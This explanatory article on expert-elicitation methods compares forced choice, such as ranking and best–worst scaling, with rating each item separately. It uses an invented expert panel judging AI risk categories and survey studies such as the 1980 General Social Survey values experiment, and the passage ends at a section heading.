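# Forced choice and independent rating in expert judgments about emerging technology

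## What is the difference between making experts choose and having them rate each item?

Expert elicitation is the practice of collecting judgments from specialists by a fixed procedure, usually because data are lacking. Analysts have used it on subjects from nuclear safety to terrorism, and they now use it to ask which uses of artificial intelligence (AI) are most likely to end in disaster. In forced choice, experts must choose among the items, for example by picking the most dangerous technology on a list or by ranking the whole list. In independent rating, they rate each item separately on a scale, so an answer about one technology does not limit the answer about the next. The two methods can produce different headline findings even when the experts and their opinions are the same.

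In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk about the method's place in public policy, Morgan stressed that experts' judgments should be carefully reasoned and that they often take the form of probability distributions, which show how likely each possible value is instead of giving a single guess. Morgan also warned against treating elicitation as a cheap alternative to doing the science.

There may be little data on a new technology. In *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022) give the example of a company that wants to know how likely its new security system is to fail. A failure would provide data, but only after a threat had got through. The company would then probably change the system, so its one data point would describe a system that no longer exists. Its decision therefore has to rest almost entirely on what experts think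 beforehand.

AI has the same problem on a larger scale. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 specialists to examine sources of numbers other than expert judgment. Benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do, indicate that a capability exists but not how likely anyone is to cause damage with it. Incident records often omit whether AI played any part, and the catastrophes that risk models are meant to anticipate have not occurred. Jackson and colleagues see the growing reliance on experts as partly a way to compensate for weak tests, but they note that experts also struggle when they have no data to calibrate on. Still, a government may have to act before better evidence arrives, and *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* counts formal elicitation among the few options in that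 situation.

### Eight ways to ask

The formats are easiest to compare by looking at how one expert would honestly answer in each. This expert and her numbers are invented. She has privately estimated the chance that each of four AI capabilities will cause a major harm by 2035. The questionnaire defines "major harm" in advance, for instance as at least $10 billion of damage. Her estimates are 60% for automated cyberattack (A); 20% for biological design (B), meaning AI that helps people design dangerous organisms; 10% for mass persuasion (C); and 50% for AI-run AI research (D), in which AI systems do the work of improving AI.

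| Format | Sample question | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one | Which of the four is likeliest to cause a major harm by 2035? | A |
| Choose a few | Which two are likeliest to do so? | A and D |
| Full ranking | Put the four in order, likeliest first. | A, D, B, C |
| Paired comparison | Which is likelier to do so, biological design or AI-run AI research? (Then every other pair.) | D |
| Best–worst scaling | Of A, B and D, which is likeliest to do so and which least likely? (Then other sets of three.) | Likeliest A, least likely B |
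| Fixed-sum allocation | Divide 100 points among the four in proportion to how likely each is. | A 43, B 14, C 7, D 36 |
| Separate importance rating | How important is it that governments prepare for automated cyberattack, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely)? (Then B, C and D.) | A 4, B 5, C 2, D 4 |
| Separate probability | What is the chance, from 0 to 100%, that automated cyberattack causes a major harm by 2035? (Then B, C and D.) | A 60%, B 20%, C 10%, D 50% |

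Choosing, ranking, comparing pairs and best–worst scaling are all forced choice, because an expert cannot favor one capability without passing over another. They differ in how much of her opinion they record. Psychologists use such formats in personality tests to discourage faking, because a job applicant who would claim to be both diligent and friendly has to say which fits better. *A Forced-Choice Neural Cognitive Diagnostic Model of Personality Testing* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring for a block of four statements. Picking the best match gives that statement 4 points and each of the others 1, so a close second scores the same as a distant last. A full ranking gives 4, 3, 2 and 1. Naming the most and least fitting gives 3 and 1, with 2 for each statement in between.

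Letting experts pick several options makes a forced choice less restrictive. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to each choose their top three concerns from 24 kinds of AI risk. The question was part of a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which experts see the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own.

Forced-choice answers don't directly record how high or low an expert's estimates are. If the invented specialist halved all four of her probabilities, her picks, rankings and comparisons would stay the same. *Study Protocol on Intentional Distortion in Personality Assessment* describes the same limit in conventionally scored forced-choice personality tests, where the scores show which of a person's traits are higher than others, and one score can rise only if another falls. Newer statistical models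 can extract scores that are comparable between people, but they require assumptions about how people choose.

Paired comparison breaks a ranking into choices between two items, but the number of questions grows quickly with the length of the list. A list of *n* items contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which makes 6 for four capabilities and 276 for the 24 risks in the Delphi study. *What Motives Do People Most Want to Know About* used both paired comparison and independent rating on the same 11 descriptions of a stranger's motives. Participants went through all 55 pairs, choosing which motive they would rather learn about, and a motive's score was the number of times they picked it, from 0 to 10. For the rating measure, participants marked their interest in each motive on a seven-point scale. A researcher can also ask how much more likely one item is than the other. In an example from Falconer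 and colleagues, an expert compares industrial and country sites on a scale from 1 to 9 and answers 7, meaning that a security failure is very strongly more probable at the industrial site.

Best–worst scaling needs fewer questions because people judge several items at once and report only the extremes. Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, covered ten life values, such as benevolence and power, with 11 sets of five or six. Every value appeared six times, and every pair of values met three times. The score is

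(times chosen as most important − times chosen as least important) / times shown,

which runs from −1 to 1. A value that someone always picks as most important gets 1, and a value that never stands out in either direction gets 0. Since the sets overlap, the scores also give some idea of the distance between items, which a ranking lacks.

Fixed-sum allocation combines features of both methods. It yields numbers, as rating does, but points given to one item must come from another, so it has the trade-off of forced choice. Whether the numbers are probabilities depends on the options. Saeri and colleagues had experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for one risk at a time. Only one level can correctly describe what happens, so the points form a probability distribution. Each risk got its own 100 points, so the judgments were independent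 from one risk to the next. In contrast, more than one of the four capabilities in the table could cause a major harm, so the specialist's probabilities add up to 140% without contradiction. Making her divide 100 points among them shows how she compares the four, but it turns her 60% for cyberattack into 43 points.

Independent rating records how important experts consider each item, provided they use the scale the same way. That is doubtful for importance scales. *Chinese Consumers' Preferences for Attributes of Fresh Milk* points out that one person's 5 may be another person's 4. An importance rating also combines several judgments. The specialist gave biological design the top mark although she thinks it much less likely than cyberattack, perhaps because she expects it to be worse or harder to undo.

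A probability has a fixed meaning, at least in principle. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) suggests asking specialists how likely an AI system is to develop a certain capability, or how likely a safeguard is to fail. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), each expert gives a best guess and a confidence interval, a range meant to contain the true value. Such ranges tend to be too narrow. Falconer and colleagues report that when researchers asked for 95% intervals, as few as 65% contained the true value.

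### Two meanings of "forced choice"

Many survey researchers use "forced-choice" in nearly the opposite sense, for a question that requires respondents to answer yes or no to every item on a list but doesn't make them choose between items. They compare it with a checklist headed "select all that apply."

*Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* (Smyth, Dillman and colleagues, 2006) uses "forced choice" to mean answering yes or no to each item. In 16 comparisons, students at Washington State University marked an average of 5.0 options per question in the yes/no format and 4.1 on a checklist. In the web surveys, they also spent about two and a half times as long on the yes/no version. Pew Research Center's *When Online Survey Respondents Only 'Select Some That Apply'* describes a larger test from 2018 that randomly assigned 4,581 American adults to one of the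 two formats and asked about unpleasant experiences. In the yes/no group, 19% said that a health insurer had denied them coverage, compared with 13% in the checklist group. Across 12 items, the yes/no figures were 8 percentage points higher on average, but the items ranked in nearly the same order.

The Center concluded that forced-choice questions give more accurate data than checklists. Survey researchers use "forced choice" for questions that ask for a yes or no on every item, so the finding supports having people judge each item separately. A psychologist might misread it as a recommendation to make people choose between items. From here on, "forced choice" means only formats in which favoring one item involves passing over another. The survey researchers' format is called "item-by-item yes/no" and counts as independent rating.

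### An invented panel

Four other invented specialists join the one from the table. Each of the five gives a separate probability, in percent, that each capability will cause the defined harm by 2035.

| | A: automated cyberattack | B: biological design | C: mass persuasion | D: AI-run AI research | Likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 50 | A |
| Expert 2 | 60 | 10 | 20 | 50 | A |
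| Expert 3 | 5 | 50 | 20 | 40 | B |
| Expert 4 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 40 | C |
| Expert 5 | 5 | 30 | 20 | 45 | D |
| Mean | 27 | 26 | 24 | 45 | |

Suppose the questionnaire asks only which capability is most likely to cause the harm. Experts 1 and 2 choose cyberattack, and the other three choose AI-run AI research, biological design and mass persuasion, one each. Cyberattack comes first with 40% of the choices, and the others get 20% each. The 40% is the share of experts who chose cyberattack, not the chance of a cyberattack. Now suppose the questionnaire asks for a separate probability for each capability, and the researcher averages the answers. AI-run AI research comes first with 45%, followed by cyberattack at 27%, biological design at 26% and mass persuasion at 24%. Averaging is one of several ways to combine the experts' answers, and the choice of method can also affect the result.

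The two methods give different results because a vote records only each expert's top choice. Three of the five experts think a harmful cyberattack very unlikely, at 5%, but they split their votes among other capabilities. All five think AI-run AI research fairly likely to cause the harm, at 40% or more, but four of them rate something else a little higher, so it gets only one vote. If Experts 1 to 4 all thought that AI-run AI research could not possibly cause the harm, they would still vote the same way, but its mean rating would drop from 45% to 9%.

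### Distortion without a known answer

Nobody can check before 2035 which headline is right. Even then the check would be weak, because if a capability causes the harm, that single event is consistent with a best estimate of either 27% or 45%. We therefore need a definition of distortion that does not depend on the true answer, and we can say that a format distorts when it changes experts' answers without changing their beliefs.

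The table shows the invented panel's beliefs, which are the same under both questions. Neither result is false, since two of the five experts do think cyberattack is the most likely. But it would be wrong to conclude from that vote that the panel sees cyberattack as the biggest danger and AI-run research as a minor one.

Researchers can't observe experts' beliefs directly, so they have to isolate the effect of the question indirectly. One way is to randomly assign people to different versions of the question, as in the 2018 experiment. Two large groups formed this way should hold much the same beliefs on average, so a clear gap between their answers comes from the question. Another way is to ask the same people twice. Liang and colleagues chose life values for their experiments because these normally change over years, so a shift within minutes suggests that the method of asking caused it.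 They also acknowledge that subjective preferences like these often have no ground truth, and that researchers can't assume in advance that either ranking or best–worst scaling comes closer to what people really think.

A deeper worry comes from the psychology of preferences. One school holds that people have stable preferences and reveal them when asked, while another holds that people construct preferences when asked, partly from the question itself. An engineer who has never put a number on the dangers of AI-run research may be constructing an answer in this way, with no settled belief for the format to distort. Random assignment still works in that case, because it shows that the format affected what the experts said.

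A difference between the two formats' results does not show which format is less accurate. Pew Research Center could call the checklist figures too low only because people are more likely to hide an addiction or a foreclosure than to invent one, so the higher figure is probably closer to the truth. That reasoning does not apply to forecasts about AI, because an expert can err upward as easily as downward.

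## What does the share of experts who pick an item tell us?

In the invented panel's vote, 40% of the experts picked cyberattack. The percentage of respondents who pick an item is called its choice share. From choice shares alone, a reader can't tell how likely the experts who picked cyberattack thought it was, or how far ahead of their second choice they placed it.

### Different opinions, identical shares

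Suppose every expert on another panel puts AI-run AI research at 41% and each of the other three capabilities at 40%. If the questionnaire asks which is most likely, they all pick AI-run AI research, and its choice share is 100%. The share would also be 100% if they all put AI-run AI research at 90% and the others at 1%. A government deciding how to divide its attention would want to know whether the gap was 1 point or 89 points, and the averages of separate ratings would show this.

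Choice shares also don't show how concerned experts are overall. If we divide every estimate in the invented panel's table by 100, the highest becomes 0.6%, so all five experts think a major harm from any of the four is very unlikely. If we instead divide the original estimates by ten and add 90, every expert puts every harm above 90%. Neither change alters the order of any expert's estimates, so the shares are the same in all three versions. The headline "experts name cyberattack as top AI danger" would therefore fit both a panel that expects none of the four harms and a panel that expects all of them.

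### What is on the list

The shares also depend on how the list is divided into items. Suppose the questionnaire lists criminal and state cyberattack separately. Expert 1 gives criminal attack a 55% chance and state attack 20%, and Expert 2 gives the reverse. Both still think there is a 60% chance of at least one, which is less than the sum because both could happen. But they now vote for different items, so each of the five items gets one vote, whereas cyberattack led before.

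Experts 1 and 2 could also have divided their 60% more evenly. If they gave each kind of attack 40%, again with some chance of both, their top item would be AI-run AI research at 50%, which would win with three of the five votes. Merging items has the opposite effect. A single item covering biological design and mass persuasion would get the votes of Experts 3 and 4 and at least tie with cyberattack.

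Leaving an item out can matter even more. Experts 1 and 2 both rank AI-run AI research second, so if the list omits cyberattack, they switch to AI-run AI research, and its share rises from 20% to 60%. The published result would show a majority for a danger that only one of the five experts considers the likeliest. An "other" option helps, but experts are probably less likely to pick an item they have to think of themselves than one on the list.

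Options can also overlap in meaning. For example, an expert might fear that AI-run research will produce the tools for a devastating cyberattack. That forecast fits two items, so two experts who agree completely could pick different ones.

A list without "none of these" also forces a vote from experts who think no item deserves one. Louviere warns in *Introduction and overview of the book*, the opening chapter of a textbook on best–worst scaling, that the best option in a set is not always acceptable. Likewise, the most likely harm on a list may still be unlikely. If the questionnaire added the option "none of these is more likely than not", Experts 3, 4 and 5 would choose it, since their top estimates are 50%, 50% and 45%. Stating the threshold is useful because a bare "none of these" would leave each expert to decide how likely a harm must be to deserve a vote.

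The table gives the result of each list for the same five experts, with their opinions unchanged.

| List | Cyberattack | Biological design | Mass persuasion | AI-run AI research | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four items | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | |
| Criminal and state cyberattack separate (55% and 20%, or the reverse) | 20% + 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | |
| Cyberattack missing | | 20% | 20% | 60% | |
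| Original four plus "none is more likely than not" | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% |

### The standard model of choice

Analysts who want more from choices than a head count usually fit a model to them. The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed the best-known one in 1959, and the economist Daniel McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, surveyed its early uses. In its common form, called multinomial logit, the probability that a respondent picks item *i* is

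P(i) = exp(v_i) / Σ exp(v_j)

Here v_i measures how strongly item *i* attracts choices, exp is the exponential function, and the sum covers every item on the list. For the invented panel, v = 0.69 for cyberattack and v = 0 for the other three items give exponentials of 2, 1, 1 and 1. Dividing each by their total of 5 reproduces the shares of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%.

The values have no fixed zero. Adding the same constant *c* to every v multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator by exp(c), which cancels. The model can therefore recover differences between items but not their level, so it can't distinguish panels that expect four disasters from panels that expect none.

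Whether the share of experts who pick an item reveals even the differences between items depends on how people choose. The psychologist Louis Thurstone suggested in 1927 that people judge with some error, so they pick the better of two options more reliably when the gap is wide. In Louviere's example, how often a traveler picks Qantas over United is used to estimate how much that traveler prefers Qantas. On this view, a share contains information about the size of a difference, provided that people's choices are sometimes inconsistent.

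Kruis, Maris and colleagues (2019), in *The physics of (ir)rational choice*, represent this wavering with a number β, which multiplies every v in the formula and measures how consistently people choose. At β = 0 they choose at random. If the v's are the ratings from the panel that rates one item at 41 and three at 40, the top item's share is 25% at β = 0, 48% at β = 1 and 98% at β = 5. The same one-point gap can therefore produce almost any share from 25% upward. Kruis and colleagues note that β is not identifiable in this setting. Doubling the gap and halving β gives the same shares, so an analyst who sees only the shares cannot tell a wide gap from consistent judgment.

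The share is also ambiguous when each expert answers only once. McFadden points out that a model in which one person's valuations vary from one choice to the next is formally equivalent to one in which different people hold fixed but different valuations. A 40% share for cyberattack could mean that 40% of the experts would always pick it, or that every expert has a 40% chance of picking it each time. Asking the same experts several times would help to distinguish these two cases.

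### Red buses and blue buses

In Luce's model the odds between two items are

P(i) / P(j) = exp(v_i − v_j)

The independence of irrelevant alternatives is the assumption that the ratio between two items' shares does not depend on what else is on the list. If people pick cyberattack twice as often as biological design from a list of four, they should also do so from a list of two or twenty. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) recounts that Luce still defended this assumption in 1977, more as a standard of rational choice than as a description of behavior.

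In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu gave an early counterexample to the model as a description of how people choose, which Kruis and colleagues quote. A listener choosing between a Debussy quartet and a Beethoven symphony takes the Debussy with probability 3/5. Now add a second recording of the symphony, by the same orchestra under another conductor, which the listener likes just as much as the first. The odds of Debussy against either Beethoven recording are 3 to 2, so the model needs weights of 3, 2 and 2, and the probability of choosing Debussy falls to 3/7. The listener would now be more likely to choose Beethoven, only because a near-duplicate was added. Intuitively, Debussy should keep its 3/5 and the two Beethoven recordings should split the rest.

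Today the example usually involves buses. In the version in *Optimal Design for Probit Choice Models with Dependent Utilities* (2020), a commuter is equally likely to take a bicycle or a red bus. Then a blue bus that differs only in color becomes available. Luce's model gives each option a probability of one third, but a sensible forecast is 50% for the bicycle and 25% for each bus.

The invented panel departs from the model in a similar way, even though each of its experts is consistent. Three items on the original list have equal shares, so the model predicts that each would get a third if cyberattack were removed. Instead, AI-run AI research gets 60%, because it is the second choice of both experts who had picked cyberattack. The model also fails when the questionnaire splits cyberattack in two. If each half keeps the old weight of 2, the weights are 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the model predicts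 that cyberattack's combined share will rise from 40% to 57%. It stays at 40%, with 20% for each half.

McFadden concluded from a similar case, with a pony and two bicycles, that any formula that uses only each item's average score and ignores which items resemble each other has the same defect. Average ratings are therefore not enough to predict how a panel would vote on a given list.

Other models can address this problem. The model in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice* (Wise and Hausman, 1978) allows a person's valuations of similar options to be correlated, but it requires more computation. The most common solution, according to *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (2021), is nested logit, in which a person first chooses a group, such as buses, and then an option within it. Grouping the two kinds of cyberattack would reproduce the panel's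 20% and 20%. But the analyst has to know which options to group. To explain why AI-run AI research gains so much when cyberattack is removed, the model would have to group those two, and the only evidence for doing so is the experts' second choices, which a questionnaire that asks for a single pick doesn't collect.

Some AI systems choose from lists with the same formula, so researchers can use them to test the effect of adding duplicates. Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026), in *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, gave a model a bank customer's question about a credit card's interest rate and annual fee. With four options, the model gave the correct one a 91% probability. After they added five rewordings of a wrong option about finding cash machines, that fell to 17%. If the copies had scored the same as the original, the formula alone would have lowered it only to about 79%. Most of the drop occurred because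 this model reads all the options together, so adding the copies changed the scores. In the worst case across their tests, five such rewordings cut accuracy from 96% to 57%. Accuracy rose back to 74% when they divided each option's weight by an estimate of its number of near-copies.

People's opinions of an item can also depend on the other items listed with it. Kruis and colleagues describe an experiment by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky in which one group chose between $6 and a nice pen, and 36% took the pen. Another group could also choose a less attractive pen. Only 2% took it, but the share choosing the nice pen rose to 46%. Vote splitting cannot explain this rise, because an extra option can only take votes away if opinions stay fixed. The worse pen seems to have made the better one look more attractive. It is unclear whether a far-fetched risk on a list would do the same for a similar,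 more plausible one, since choosing a reward is very different from forecasting a disaster.

### Answers with a fixed total

Each expert gets one vote when choosing a single item, or 100 points to divide among the items. Either way, every expert's answers add up to the same total. Giving more to one item leaves less for the others, so the items appear to compete.

Let x_i be what an expert gives to item *i*. Because the total never varies, it cannot rise or fall along with x_i, so the covariance of x_i with the total (a measure of how far two quantities move together) is zero. Written out,

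Var(x_i) + Σ Cov(x_i, x_j) = 0, where the sum covers every other item j.

An item's variance is positive whenever experts differ about it, so its covariances with the other items must add up to a negative number. If all items have the same variance, the average correlation between them is −1/(n − 1), where *n* is the number of items.

The invented panel shows how misleading this can be. In the separate ratings, experts who worry more about cyberattack also tend to worry more about AI-run AI research. The correlation is 0.91, and the two experts who put cyberattack at 60% also give the highest estimates for AI-run AI research. If the same experts divide 100 points in proportion to their estimates, the correlation is −0.30, and if they cast one vote each, it is −0.41. A researcher with only the votes might conclude that the field is divided into rival camps.

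The effect weakens as the list grows. If all items vary equally, their average correlation is −0.33 on a list of four but only −0.04 on a list of 24. A strongly negative correlation on a long list therefore probably reflects something besides the fixed total, unless a few items attract nearly all the votes and so behave like a short list.

### Choosing several items

Many questionnaires ask experts to choose *k* items from *n*. The shares of experts who pick each item then add up to *k* × 100%, and someone picking at random would include any given item with probability *k*/*n*. This chance baseline is 25% for one item out of four, 50% for two out of four, and 12.5% for the AI experts who each named three risks from 24.

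A share means little without the share expected by chance. If the invented panel chooses two items instead of one, AI-run AI research gets 100%, cyberattack and biological design get 40% each, and mass persuasion gets 20%. Cyberattack still gets 40%, but the share expected by chance has risen from 25% to 50%, so cyberattack has gone from well above chance to below it. AI-run AI research has risen from 20% to 100% because experts can now include their second choice.

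The baseline is also the average share. If everyone picks three items from a list of 24, the shares must average 12.5%. If any risk is above that figure, at least one other must be below it, even if the experts consider all 24 serious. A low share therefore shows that other items seemed more pressing, not that the experts consider the risk small.

Small departures from the baseline may be noise. If 272 experts each picked three of 24 items at random, the standard deviation of an item's share would be about 2 percentage points, so a share of 10% or 15% would be unremarkable. For five experts choosing one item of four, it would be about 19 points, so the invented panel's 40% for cyberattack could also be chance. The baseline also assumes that everyone uses all their picks. If experts may choose "up to three" and many stop at one, the share expected by chance is lower than *k/n*, and the researcher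 should replace *k* with the average number of picks.

### The case for choosing

Choice shares preserve disagreement that an average can hide. Two experts put cyberattack at 60% and three put it at 5%, so the panel's mean of 27% matches no one's estimate. The individual ratings also show this split, but readers can see it only if the researchers publish more than the averages.

The better argument for forced choice is that experts must pass over other items to pick one. An expert who rates risks one at a time can mark all 24 as extremely important, leaving a ministry with no idea where to start. Choosing is also quick, since one pick replaces 24 ratings, and it avoids differences in how people use rating scales. Louviere says this last advantage attracted market researchers to best–worst scaling.

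Louviere also describes a case in which asking people to choose affected a real decision. In 1992, Louviere and Adam Finn used best–worst scaling to measure public concern about food safety. People in the sample cared little about food safety compared with other issues, and the finding helped to prevent a costly publicly funded campaign to convince them that their food was safe. Louviere developed the method and so is not a neutral source, but a survey that asked about food safety alone could plausibly have suggested the opposite, since few people would call it unimportant.

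Asking experts to pick items suits decisions that also require picking a limited number of options. If an agency can fund only two programs, "which two would you fund?" is close to the question it has to answer, and the share is the percentage of experts who would fund each one. Experts should pick as many items as the agency can fund, because the number of picks can change the ranking. The invented panel would put cyberattack first if asked for one item and AI-run AI research first if asked for two. The wording has to match the decision too, because money does not always do the most good when spent on the most likely harm. An expert who thinks cyberattack is most likely might still fund work on biological design if a small sum there would prevent more damage.

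## Do ranking and separate rating give the same order?

In the invented panel, the top danger depended on whether members chose among the dangers or rated each one. Researchers who have tried both formats in real surveys have usually found nearly the same order. The formats differ more in the gaps between items and in the correlations, which show whether people who rate one item highly also tend to rate another highly.

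The best-known experiment was part of the 1980 General Social Survey. Interviewers asked 1,468 American adults about 13 qualities that a child might have, such as honesty, good manners and curiosity, and randomly assigned each person to one of two formats. About a third rated each quality separately on a five-point scale from "not at all important" to "extremely important". The rest did a shortened ranking, naming the three most desirable qualities and the best of those, then the three least important and the least important of all. Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, found that the two formats gave a similar overall order but a different pattern of differences between individuals.

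*The Measurement of Values for Children*, a report on the same experiment, gives results for the 973 parents in the sample, of whom 655 ranked the qualities and 318 rated them. In both formats, the top quality was honesty, the bottom one was acting as a boy or girl should, and the same five qualities took the top five places. Spearman's rank correlation between the two orders was 0.97, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones.

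| Quality | Ranked among the three most desirable | Rated extremely important |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 66% | 66% |
| Good sense and sound judgment | 41% | 40% |
| Obeys parents | 32% | 45% |
| Self-control | 14% | 36% |
| Neat and clean | 6% | 25% |
| Acts as a boy or girl should | 3% | 25% |

Everyone who ranked had to name three qualities, so the first column would add up to 300% if the table listed all 13. The second would add up to about 445%, so the average parent called four or five qualities extremely important. Honesty got 66% either way, but the less popular qualities got much higher percentages in the ratings. Only 6% of parents put neatness in their top three, but 25% rated it extremely important. A reporter could accurately write either that few parents make neatness a priority or that one in four cares about it a great deal.

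The average ratings of the qualities in second to fifth place were also within 0.02 points of each other on the five-point scale, a difference far too small to establish with 318 people. In the ranking, which the researchers also scored in five steps, the same four qualities were spread over 0.25 points. The two formats agreed about the top of the list, but the ratings alone would not have justified that order.

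Comparisons on other subjects have given similar results. Soutar (2021) found a rank correlation of 0.88 between seven-point ratings of business strategies and best–worst choices among them. Reviewing earlier work, Moors, Vriens and colleagues (2016) note in *Two of a kind* that the formats tend to agree on the most and least important items and differ on those in between. A person's ranking matches their own ratings much less closely than the group's average ranking matches its average ratings. According to *The Measurement of Values for Children*, this is mainly because ratings allow ties.

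### What goes with what

Ranking and rating led to very different conclusions about which opinions go together. The researchers ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits behind many answers. They found a single dimension in the rankings, with parents who value self-direction (good judgment, curiosity) at one end and parents who value conformity (obedience, good manners) at the other. In the ratings they found two separate traits with a correlation of +0.68, so parents who valued self-direction more also tended to value conformity more.

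Personal differences in using the scale can explain why the order survived and the correlations did not. Suppose that a person's rating of item *j* is

x_j = a + b_j

Here *a* is the person's general level across all the items, and b_j is how far item *j* stands above or below it. When we average over people, the general levels add the same amount to every item, so they don't affect the order of the averages. They do affect the correlations. If *a* is unrelated to the b's, the covariance of two items is

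Cov(x_j, x_k) = Var(a) + Cov(b_j, b_k)

Var(*a*) is positive whenever people differ in their general level, so it pushes every pair of items toward a positive correlation. If one expert rates cyberattack 5 and mass persuasion 4, and another rates them 3 and 2, they agree about the difference between the two risks, but across the panel, concern about one seems to go with concern about the other. In a ranking, *a* disappears, because adding the same amount to all of a person's ratings doesn't change their order.

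This assumes that the scale has enough room. On a five-point scale, an expert who would like to give a 5 and a 6 has to give two 5s, and the difference between the items is lost. Survey researchers call this end-piling, and it is common when everything on the list is desirable, as honesty and good manners are. A list of AI risks has the same problem, since somebody thinks each item is serious.

Rankings distort correlations in the opposite direction. Because ranks have a fixed total, higher scores for some items mean lower scores for others. *The Measurement of Values for Children* points out that in factor analysis, the weights linking the items to any underlying dimension must therefore add up to zero, so a ranking can only produce dimensions that contrast some items with others. The informative part of the result is that self-direction and conformity ended up at opposite ends, since the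 method would have produced two ends anyway.

Treating *a* as mere noise would be a mistake, because an expert who rates all 24 risks on a list as extremely important may be rushing or may believe they all are. Moors and colleagues make the same point about jobs. Work matters a great deal to most people, so high ratings for every aspect of a job can be sincere. If they are, a ranking discards a real opinion.

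### Are equal ratings a shortcut?

Giving many items the same or nearly the same rating is called nondifferentiation. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, suspected that much of it was a way to save effort. Satisficing, a term they took from Herbert Simon, means settling for a satisfactory answer instead of looking for the best one. A person who satisfices when rating a list can give every item the same rating.

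Of the 468 adults who rated the 13 qualities in 1980, 9.8% gave all of them the same rating, and 42% gave the same rating to at least nine. Krosnick and Alwin removed these people in stages and recalculated the correlation between valuing self-direction and valuing conformity. Their model included a separate factor for each person's general rating level, which is why the correlation for the full sample is slightly negative instead of strongly positive.

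| People left out | Share of the sample left out | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | −0.12 |
| Same rating for all 13 qualities | 10% | −0.12 |
| Same rating for at least 11 | 21% | −0.27 |
| Same rating for at least 9 | 42% | −0.43 |
| Same rating for at least 8 | over 42% | −0.47 |

As the sample shrank, the ratings looked more like the rankings. The link between education and valuing self-direction grew in size from 0.15 to 0.35, as expected from the ranking studies. Krosnick and Alwin reported this test in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis* (1988) and concluded that ranking may be the better way to measure values.

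The table supports a weaker conclusion. Removing the people who gave 13 identical ratings, the clearest cases of satisficing, did not change the correlation. It changed when people who had made some distinctions were removed, and more than two-fifths of the sample had to be dropped to bring it close to −0.47. The procedure itself may also have produced some of the change. Anyone who values both self-direction and conformity highly will give similar ratings to most of the list, so dropping people with similar ratings removes many of those who would make the correlation positive. Krosnick and Alwin acknowledge that equal ratings can reflect real preferences and that they could only speculate about how much each cause contributed.

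Better evidence for ranking is that education, occupation, income, race and religion together explained 44% of the differences between parents on the dimension derived from the rankings, but only 27% on the closest equivalent from the ratings. If forced rankings were largely arbitrary, they should have been harder to predict. However, *The Measurement of Values for Children* cites a 1980 study of a different list of values in which ratings had somewhat better predictive validity than rankings.

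People can also take a shortcut when ranking, by picking from the top of the list. Moors and colleagues found that people who ranked favored items near the top because of their position, while people who rated did not. Ranking is also slower, taking three times as long as rating by one estimate.

### Choosing first, then rating

A questionnaire can combine forced choice with rating. In two mail surveys of the general public, some people only rated a list of personal values, while others picked their most and least important values before rating the whole list. Those who picked first used more of the scale and clustered less at the top, and their ratings were more strongly related to other measures. In other experiments, both this method and ranking the full list before rating it spread the ratings out more than rating alone. The improvement appeared with 9 values and with 18, and on both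 a 10-point scale and a scale from 0 to 100, so a finer scale is not a substitute for having people compare the values.

Ranking first does not always help. In a study in four Western countries, it worked for students but not for their parents. It can also lower the ratings. Moors and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which people gave consistently lower ratings if they had ranked the same items beforehand. Someone who wants to know which AI risks a panel considers most important can accept lower ratings, but tracking the panel's level of concern from year to year would require the same sequence of ranking and rating every time.

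### The same people, two months apart

Most experiments give each format to a different group, so they can't show whether the same person would express the same priorities in both. Moors and colleagues asked 5,492 members of a Dutch internet panel twice, at least two months apart, about 17 aspects of a job. One group ranked both times, one rated both times, one switched from ranking to rating, and one switched from rating to ranking. To rank, people named the three most important aspects and the least important one.

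They sorted respondents by latent class analysis, which finds groups of people with similar patterns of answers. For the ratings, their model estimated each person's general level (the *a* in the formula above) and used only how far each rating was above or below it. Two groups appeared in both formats. One cared most about the work itself, such as interesting tasks and responsibility, and the other about benefits around it, such as pay, hours and job security. The table, calculated from the published percentages, shows how many people from each group were in the matching group the second time.

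| Format, first and second time | Stayed in the "work itself" group | Stayed in the "benefits" group |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked, then ranked | 79% | 90% |
| Rated, then rated | 62% | 80% |
| Rated, then ranked | 71% | 71% |
| Ranked, then rated | 48% | 63% |

Moors and colleagues call the agreement between formats surprisingly high. It is well above chance, since only 23% and 39% in the last row would have stayed in the same group if the two answers were unrelated. But people who switched from ranking to rating were considerably less consistent than people who ranked twice, partly because the ratings produced four groups and the rankings three, so people who rated the second time had more groups they could move to.

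The extra group was made up of people who rated everything much alike, about 13% of those who rated in the first round. When they had to rank two months later, they divided among the three ranking groups in about the same proportions as everyone else. Moors and colleagues conclude that making such people choose does not bias the results. The finding doesn't show that each of them chose thoughtfully, but it eases the worry that forced answers from indifferent people will outweigh everyone else's.

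Pay was an exception to the similarity between rankings and ratings. Among people who cared most about benefits, it was the most strongly favored of all 17 aspects in the rankings, but in the ratings it fell behind pleasant colleagues, equal treatment and job security. Moors and colleagues guess that people are comfortable naming pay among three priorities, since everyone works for a living, but reluctant to rate it above everything else. AI researchers might be similarly reluctant to rate an unfashionable risk highly, but the Dutch data don't test that.

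### Checklists and yes/no answers

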